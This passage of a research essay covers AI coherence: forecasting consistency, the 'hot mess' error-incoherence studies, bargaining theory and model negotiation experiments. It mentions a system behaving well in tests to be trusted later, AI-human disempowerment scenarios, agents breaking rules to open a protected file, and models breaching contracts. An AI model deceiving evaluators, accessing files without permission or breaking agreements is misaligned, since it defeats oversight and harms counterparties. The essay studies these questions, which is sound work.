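|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

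The two methods that removed every violation either improved accuracy the least or reduced it. Without the written reasoning as evidence, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of its gain depended on that reasoning.

Contradictions between a model's answers are still a useful warning of error. In all seven models Potash tested, the answers that disagreed most with the model's other answers were about two to five times as far from the truth as those that agreed. But the disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. Where it was largest, the figure implied by the other answers was closer to the truth than the original answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

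Before any correction, Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Yet the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 points. A forecaster can therefore do much better than guessing while being far from coherent. Incoherence still limits accuracy, because if the two probabilities add up to 122%, at least one must be 11 points or more from the true probability.

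## Whether more capable systems behave less coherently

The GPT-5.1 forecaster was fairly accurate despite its contradictions. Some researchers even suspect that systems become less coherent as they become more capable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed this in 2023 as the "hot mess" theory of intelligence. He was thinking of humans, who are clever but often undermine their own plans.

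### A survey of creatures, companies and machines

His first evidence was a survey of colleagues, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

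He asked the first group to judge how capable each entity was, ignoring how well it used its abilities. He asked the second group how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour, how closely its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. The more intelligent the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. This was true of living creatures, AI models and organizations.

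One problem is that simple things are easier to describe as pursuing a goal. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" covers nearly everything a thermostat does, but no short phrase covers everything Google does. A reader makes this point in the comments on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about the later research, and adds that the survey's questions measure different things. A company that sells advertising, makes phones and runs data centres has no single simple goal, but its divisions may rarely interfere with one another.

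The choice of entries could also have produced the pattern among organizations. If people think only of institutions that are unusually clever or unusually well run, the ones on the list that aren't clever will mostly be well run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general. The survey was also small and informal. Its participants largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence varied so much that they may have understood the question differently.

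Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent system can get more done. Another commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. If a company becomes ten times as capable but puts half as large a share of its effort to good use, it still achieves five times as much.

### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models' mistakes. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

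error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. A kitchen scale that always shows 100 grams too much has only bias, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight has only variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance),

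with both parts added up over all the questions in a set. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers originally called this measure "incoherence" but changed the name after readers complained. One of them, replying to RobertM, suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure concerns erratic behaviour, not violations of the preference axioms.

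The researchers used tasks with a clear target, because bias has no meaning without one.

| Task | What the models did | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixed 500 problems in real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about matters such as being switched off | The answer labelled as safe |
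| Synthetic optimizer | Moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. These models all date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

On a single pass-or-fail task, such as a software test, error-incoherence equals the model's pass rate. If the model passes in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by the error leaves p. When a model improves from passing 20% of the time to 80%, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Over many tests, the measure is higher when more of the failures occur on tests that the model often passes rather than on tests that it hardly ever passes.

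### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the models wrote, or how many actions they took, before finishing. The more the models wrote or did, the higher their error-incoherence. The researchers consider this their most robust finding. It held for science questions, software tasks, the synthetic optimizer and multiple-choice safety questions, though for the safety questions the researchers showed only the sets with a noticeable trend.

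Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The models were about equally accurate in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. For example, when a model reasons briefly, it might always get one question right and another wrong, but when it reasons at length, it might get each right half the time. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

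This doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. A model may write more on attempts where it is already uncertain, and a long argument can support more of the possible answers than a short one. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That suggests extra reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

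Averaging several answers reduces variance much more. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts. If a model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging four answers reduces this to 0.43, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 0.09. But an agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

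### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how much the largest model wrote about each one. Accuracy rose with model size, fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

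Results were similar in other model families. RobertM points out that in Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In Meta's Llama 3 models, it didn't rise even on the hardest MMLU questions. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Larger models could produce this pattern just by being right more often. Suppose two models each answer ten hard questions and ten easy ones, and we mark each answer right or wrong.

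| Questions | Small model | Error-incoherence | Large model | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Gets each right 10% of the time | 0.10 | Gets each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Easy | Gets nine right 80% of the time and one never | 0.51 | Gets nine right every time and one never | 0 |

The large model does better on both sets, but its errors are more incoherent on the hard questions and less incoherent on the easy ones. The example holds regardless of either model's goals.

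The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in the synthetic experiment. The researchers wrote a program that moves downhill in small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step, then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

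Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models got stuck because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias reflects a lack of ability rather than a different objective. The variance also has a different source than in the other experiments. These models always chose their most likely prediction, so the variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same task.

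The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. Of all the ways a system could move from one state to the next, almost none amount to steady progress towards a fixed goal, so developers have to train a system to make such progress. RobertM answers with a reply he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of those ways produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says the point is that every useful property takes work. But developers are working hard on reliable agents, so we can't tell from the argument how erratic those agents will be.

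RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about how to combine the results on model size. Sohl-Dickstein counts three settings and finds that incoherence clearly rises with size in two (the survey and the synthetic optimizer), with a mixed result in the third. But only the third measured language models' own errors, so it deserves more weight than a small opinion survey or a model that imitates an optimizer's steps. The evidence does support Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion, which is only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent.

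### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM's main criticism is that error-incoherence does not measure how large the error is. Suppose one system has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Another has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, so its total error is 0.05 and its error-incoherence is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. The second system counts as far more incoherent, even though its total error is one-eighth as large. Its variance is also smaller, so it is the better choice even for someone who mainly fears erratic behaviour.

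Hägele and colleagues chose the ratio because they expect total error to fall as models improve, and they want to know whether the remaining failures will come from a single cause or be scattered mistakes. They think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

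Sohl-Dickstein defends the ratio on similar grounds. He says that AI companies work to reduce errors overall but hardly try to influence which kind remains. If the remaining error is mostly variance, he expects that a system pursuing an unwanted goal won't do so consistently across copies or over time. One of RobertM's commenters adds that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time. His example is an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead.

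This is a good reason to study the ratio, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the wrong goal. Some models in the experiments gave a probability for each answer. If a model knows nothing about a question and always assigns 25% to each of four answers, its answers have no variance, so its error is all bias.

A high value can't rule out a wrong goal either. RobertM worries about a system that behaves well during tests in order to be trusted later. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. But the bias would show up only if the tests included a situation in which the system acted on the wrong goal. The measure also takes the developers' target as given. If they reward the wrong thing, a model can hit their target every time and still do harm. Hägele and colleagues worry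 that this kind of failure will come to dominate as models improve.

Some variation isn't a failure. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, since a predictable player loses. If a researcher treated one move as correct, two-thirds of the player's moves would count as errors. Miscounting variation as error is a minor concern for arithmetic, but it matters more for the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers had no target and measured only how much the answers differed. A model can word its reasons in many ways and still give the same answer.

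### Longer tasks

AI systems kept succeeding at longer tasks while critics and defenders argued about errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that their time horizon, the length of task they complete about half the time, has doubled every 89 days since 2024, equivalent to about seventeenfold growth per year. The estimate from METR's previous set of tasks was 109 days, or about tenfold growth per year, so the rate depends considerably on the choice of tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

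*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out any reasoning before it answers. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. This newer estimate covers a different ability from METR's, so the two aren't comparable, but it matters for the finding about long reasoning. If newer models can do the same work with less written reasoning, the amount that older models wrote may be a poor guide to how erratic the newer ones will be.

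A system can become able to complete longer tasks without its errors becoming systematic. Suppose a task fails as soon as the system makes one slip, and each step has a 1% chance of a slip. The system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If the chance of a slip falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps. The slips are rarer but may be just as random. A system that can notice and repair its slips will get further still.

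A long task does require some consistency of purpose. Suppose an AI system has to rewrite a company's billing software in a new programming language, which would take a skilled person 16 hours. It has to keep track of its goal, remember its early decisions and avoid undoing its own work. If it switched between two designs every hour, it would never finish. One of RobertM's commenters calls this ability to put many things together "absolute coherence", and distinguishes it from "relative coherence", which is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google has gained a great deal of absolute coherence since it had ten employees, even if it has lost some relative coherence.

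The expected-utility axioms require much more than this. The company supplies the aim, so the system needn't rank every possible outcome. It may have a preferential gap between two databases, as long as it picks one and sticks with it. It may have Allais preferences about gambles that never come up in billing. It may prefer a blue invoice to a green one, green to grey and grey to blue, if it chooses a colour once and moves on. That cycle would cause trouble only if the system kept changing the colour, and its developer could prevent this by limiting how often it may do so.

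## Whether different agents need coherence to bargain

A company can tell an AI system to rewrite its billing software. When two agents have different goals and neither can give the other orders, they have to bargain. The standard theory of bargaining assumes that both agents are coherent, but it doesn't follow that incoherent agents can't bargain.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash published the theory in 1950. He described a negotiation by all the pairs of utilities that two parties could reach together, plus the disagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail. He then looked for a rule that would pick one pair in every negotiation and meet four axioms:

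- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equal utility.
- Independence of scale: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: ruling out agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement.

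Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Suppose a miller and a baker have to divide 100 sacks of flour, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. The miller's utility for x sacks is x, and the baker's utility for y sacks is √y.

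| Miller's sacks | Baker's sacks | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 353.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 379.5 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 384.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 357.8 |

The product x√(100 − x) is largest when x = 2(100 − x), so the miller gets about 66.7 sacks and the baker about 33.3.

We can see why the axioms lead to this agreement by rescaling each party's utility so that the agreement gives each of them 1. No possible division then gives them utilities that add up to more than 2. The even split, for example, gives 0.75 and 1.22. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were possible, the parties' positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would give each of them 1. Removing the pairs that no division can produce doesn't change that result.

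The baker gets less only because she is averse to risk, which is why expected utility matters. Both she and the miller prefer more flour to less, but she likes a guaranteed 25 sacks as much as a coin toss between 100 sacks and none, because √25 is half of √100. If only her ranking of guaranteed amounts counted, y would describe her preferences as well as √y does, and the same rule would give an even split. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fix her utility function except for its zero and unit, and Nash's third axiom ensures that those don't affect the split.

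Even coherent parties may prefer another rule. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom and got a solution in which each party receives the same fraction of the most utility it could hope for. Under this solution, the miller would get 61.8 sacks and the baker 38.2.

### When preferences cycle or have gaps

If one party's preferences form a cycle, no utility function represents them, so Nash's method can't be used. An efficient agreement may also be impossible. Suppose the board in Bales's example is renting an office, its plans X, Y and Z are three leases, and the landlord likes all three equally. Whichever lease they sign, the board prefers another that would suit the landlord just as well.

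The board can still rent an office. If all its members prefer any of the leases to having no office, the board gains from whichever one the landlord offers. But once the board signs, she could charge it for a series of amendments that lead back to the first lease. The board can protect itself with a rule against reopening signed contracts.

Preferential gaps make the outcome less definite. Suppose the baker's attitude to risk is partly unsettled, so that a range of utility functions, from √y to y, describes her. She prefers one option to another only when every function in the range ranks it higher. Nash's rule then gives her anywhere from 33.3 to 50 sacks, depending on the function. She and the miller can settle on any of these divisions, but the theory doesn't predict which.

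Bargaining is more awkward when an agent has no preference between a deal and no deal. If a collector offers someone a Fabergé egg for her wedding album and she has no preference between trading and keeping it, adding a dollar to the offer probably won't make her prefer the trade. She may accept or refuse, and the collector can't rely on small concessions to persuade her.

### Bargaining outside expected utility

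In 1992 Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson restated Nash's solution in terms of preferences. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* explains that they used the physical outcomes that Nash's utilities represent. An agreement meets their definition if, whenever one party would accept some risk of breakdown to get a different agreement, the other would accept the same risk to keep this one.

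The even split of flour fails because the miller would accept a 22% risk of getting nothing to raise his share to 66.7 sacks, but the baker wouldn't run that risk to keep her 50. The miller's gamble is worth about 52 sacks to him (0.78 × 66.7), more than his current 50, while the baker prefers 33.3 sacks for certain. A split of 66.7 and 33.3 doesn't fail this way, because the baker would accept a risk of at most 18% to get an even split, and the miller would accept up to 25% to prevent it.

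This test also works for some agents that violate Independence. Suppose the baker is a pessimist who treats a chance p of the better prize as if it were p², which can give her Allais preferences. Under the test, the miller then gets 80 sacks and the baker gets 20, because she is more afraid of a breakdown. Her incoherence doesn't prevent an agreement, and a coherent baker whose utility was the fourth root of y would also get 20.

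Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson still assume that each party has complete and transitive preferences, so the board can't use their version to decide which lease to sign.

### Coherent parties as an incoherent group

An agreement can also be incoherent even when everyone who makes it is coherent. Majority voting causes this in Bales's example of a board, and mutual vetoes cause it in Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example. Suppose a group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the group and its members are all coherent, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, such as w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for two members.

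Many people would dislike the results. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert. With equal weights and equal utilities, giving the ticket to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all have the same value. A group that prefers the coin toss because it's fairer violates Independence, since the toss only mixes two options that the group likes equally.

Nash's product favours the coin toss as well. The toss gives each of them an expected gain of 1/2, for a product of 1/4, while handing the ticket to either one gives a product of 0. So a pair who always rank their options by Nash's product are incoherent as a pair, even if both are coherent individually. An observer couldn't tell this from a single negotiation, because any Nash agreement also maximizes some weighted sum of their gains, with weights that change from one negotiation to the next.

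Harsanyi's result also requires the members to agree about probabilities. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if two coherent people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, any coherent agent that shares all their common strict preferences must have the same preferences as one of them. Their 1991 paper *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* lets the value of a prize depend on the circumstances, and still finds that a coherent compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

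*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows why with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give a cake to one of them or split it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot averages their beliefs and utilities, it splits the cake, and each gets 20. But both would prefer the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

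No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and then it should do so whatever the colour. Critch proves that an efficient policy must instead maximize, at every step,

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

P₁ is the probability Alice assigned to what the robot has observed, and E₁ is the utility she would expect from its next action. P₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets the cake.

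Over time, the robot therefore gives more weight to whoever predicts its observations better. If Alice gives a 60% probability to what the robot observes each day and Bob gives 40%, her weight after ten days is about 58 times his. Bob agreed to this in advance because he expected to win the bet.

To an outsider, the robot's goals seem to drift. Critch shows that it also behaves like a single agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility matters, and in the other, Bob's beliefs are true and only his utility matters. An observer can call the robot coherent on that basis, but Critch acknowledges that there is really no hidden fact about which world the robot is in.

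His theorem doesn't settle which efficient robot the parties should build. A robot that serves only Alice is efficient too, so they still have to agree on their starting weights. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't want to revise their own beliefs. In practice, as Critch points out, Alice might exaggerate how well she'd do without Bob to get a larger weight.

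### Why coherent parties fail to agree

Exaggeration of this kind can stop coherent people from making deals that would benefit both of them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem can't be eliminated in general. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that it is worth more to the buyer. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure makes them trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer and only then.

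If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best such procedure has them trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They trade 28% of the time, instead of the 50% of the time that the buyer values the item more, and realize about 84% of the possible gains. For example, a seller who values the item at $50 would keep it even if the buyer valued it at $60. This can happen even when both have perfectly coherent preferences and beliefs, because each is holding out for a better price.

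The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. Suppose two countries claim land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 40 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. They may still fight because each has a reason to overstate its strength. Fearon's other main explanation is that they can't make binding promises. Suppose one country's chance of winning will fall to 20% next year. War will then be worth 70 to its rival, which will leave it no more than 30. If the rival can't commit to asking for less, the weakening country may do better by fighting now, which is worth 40.

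Advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that countries can't, for example by letting others inspect their programs. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni argues that such commitments can cause conflict. In his model, two AI systems choose programs that will bargain for them. A program's demands can depend on the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Bargaining fails if one side is committed to getting 50% and the other to getting 70%.

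Each side could avoid this by finding out what the other has committed to before committing itself. But if Bob knows that Alice is watching, he has a reason to commit to a high demand so that she will adapt to it. Alice may therefore block herself from learning his commitments, to show him that he can't influence her. Bob can do the same, and both may then commit without knowing the other's demand.

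Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing something. Each can demand 70% or 30% of it, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100%. If Alice thinks there's a 60% chance that Bob will demand 30%, she demands 70%, because that gives her 42% on average, while demanding 30% gives her only 30%. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, because their beliefs are wrong even though they obey the probability axioms.

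DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the systems maximize expected utility, so conflicts like this don't depend on whether they are coherent. He does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that the parties have no private information, so the problem he describes would remain even if Fearon's two problems were solved. His model covers only two parties at a time, without reputations, and leaves out developers who might train their systems to cooperate.

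### Agreements between people and AI systems

Goldstein doubts that language models can be ideally rational, but still wants people to make contracts with AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and powerful AI systems with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then make many small trades, and the prospect of future trades would give each a reason to keep the peace.

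For example, suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 20 to the attacker after losses. If they can trade only once, a side gains more by attacking. If there's always a 90% chance of another trade, peace is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so a side gains more by trading. If that chance is 80%, peace is worth only 15, and a side again gains more by attacking.

Fearon's argument about commitment raises a serious problem for this proposal. If AI systems become much more capable each year, an attack may later be worth 40 to them, and human labour may be worth less to them. People who foresee this might attack first, even while trade is profitable. Courts could help only while they could enforce judgments against the stronger side.

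Incoherence seems a smaller obstacle. Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems to corporations, which already have these rights even though a corporation's board can have cyclic preferences. Before enforcing a company's contract, courts consider who had the authority to sign it, not whether the company's preferences are transitive. If the company breaks its promise, they make it pay.

Those questions are harder for a language model because a developer can run thousands of copies of it, and its preferences may depend on the role it has been given. The parties would have to decide whether a promise made in one conversation binds every copy. Stable values would make a system easier to trust, but the proposal works only if the system also acts on them, so that a reward changes what it does. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had consistent preferences between outcomes but didn't write better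 essays when doing so would bring about the outcomes they preferred. A contract that rewarded such a model with one of those outcomes might not improve its work.

### Shared norms instead of axioms

AI systems with different goals might manage with shared rules instead of shared axioms, just as people who disagree about most things stop at the same red lights. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should do what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Since it usually can't hold that negotiation, it should approximate the result by whichever method is worth the effort.

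Their methods range from quick to laborious. The system can follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or have them actually negotiate. In one example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. A system that treats the ban as a quick substitute for asking the neighbours can conclude that the ban needn't apply that night.

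In one version of the idea, the system picks the method m that maximizes

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − cost of m],

where each Δu is what one person gains compared with not cooperating. The first part is Nash's product, so this version still needs a utility function for everyone. Levine and colleagues note that much of their account would work with other ideals, including ones that don't measure well-being in numbers.

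Subtracting a cost from Nash's product also causes a problem, because the result depends on the units of utility. Suppose following a rule gives a product of 6 at a cost of 1, and simulating a negotiation gives 8 at a cost of 4. The rule is better, by 5 to 4. Doubling the numbers for one person's utility doesn't change her preferences, but it makes the simulation better, by 12 to 11. To fix the units, developers would have to make a further judgment about how to compare people's gains.

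Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule to help people. In one kind of case, an agent needs a protected file from a collaborator it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone, and in the 120 hard ones it would benefit everyone involved.

| Instruction to the model | Accuracy | Length of answers |
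|---|---|---|
| Apply the relevant rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Choose between these two methods first | High on easy cases, better than rules alone on hard ones | In between |

Choosing a method first helped most with o4-mini, the smallest of the four models. But the researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases they counted as correct the answer one finds by simulating a negotiation. The results show that models can follow these instructions and save effort, but not that the people affected would accept the answers. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that their cases cover a narrow range of moral conflicts.

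A simulated agreement isn't an actual agreement. The collaborator might have let the agent open the file, but she never agreed to it, and an agent that wants the file has a reason to imagine that she would. Levine and colleagues reserve actual negotiation mainly for new situations that affect several parties, but the system still has to recognize when it is in such a situation.

Nash's rule can also be unfair, because each person's share depends on what they would have without an agreement. If two people with utilities equal to their shares divide 100 units, and one would get 40 if talks failed while the other would get nothing, the rule gives them 70 and 30. An AI system that follows it preserves whatever advantage the first person started with. Existing norms can be unfair in the same way, such as when powerful people wrote them.

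### Trading and contracting experiments

Experiments have tested how well artificial agents bargain, though not yet how coherence affects their bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but the value of any other colour varied from player to player between 10 cents and $1, and each player knew only their own values. If a blue chip was worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both could gain if the first gave the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player proposed three trades, and the players kept whatever they gained as a bonus.

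The researchers then replayed the same games with language models and with Bayesian agents they had programmed. Each Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to the other players' values, updated them after every response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

| Players | Share of the largest possible total gain | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they offered; often rejected |
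| People | 54–69% | Offered about as many chips as they asked for |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Offered more chips than they asked for; usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Similar to GPT-4o's |

The Bayesian agents were the most coherent players by design, and they did best. But they also had the advantage of being programmed to assume that other players accept any trade that immediately benefits them, which was exactly true because the other players were copies. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one group, so the experiment provides little evidence about agreement between unlike agents. The researchers also assigned everyone's preferences and didn't measure coherence. Even so, the language models sometimes proposed trades that would have lost them money, given their assigned values.

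Mixing different kinds of agents in the same game could change the results considerably. Giving up five chips for one doesn't hurt a language model when the other players are equally generous copies of it, but a Bayesian agent would keep taking such trades. The language models were also from 2024, so current ones may bargain quite differently.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) paired different newer models with each other. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in ordinary English. One model played a customer with a budget, and the other a supplier who had to buy ingredients. In some versions, prices changed at random, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

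The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, so unlike models can make deals. These deals were close to efficient when nothing was left to chance, but in one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Over all versions, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. The models hardly ever included clauses for what should happen if something went wrong, although such clauses could have made both sides better off. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the models, even though neither side revealed its private information.

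Sajja and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep their contracts, using ready-made contracts and a partner that complied for as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Opus 5 did so in 42% of games as a supplier, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. When the partner broke the contract first, the models nearly always stopped complying too, though Opus 5 was slow to do so as a supplier.

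The main experiments didn't test the models' coherence, and the breaches can be explained without incoherence. The models were told to maximize utility, the game had no courts or reputations, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended up with more as a customer than a program that kept its contracts. A supplier whose customer always pays on time maximizes its utility by taking the money and delivering nothing. A perfectly coherent agent with the same instructions would therefore break its contracts too, unless it could bind itself in advance, as in McClennen's resolute choice.

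Other changes to the instructions made more difference. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. As suppliers, the models then earned considerably less than the program that kept its contracts, so they still had trouble making honest contracts profitable.
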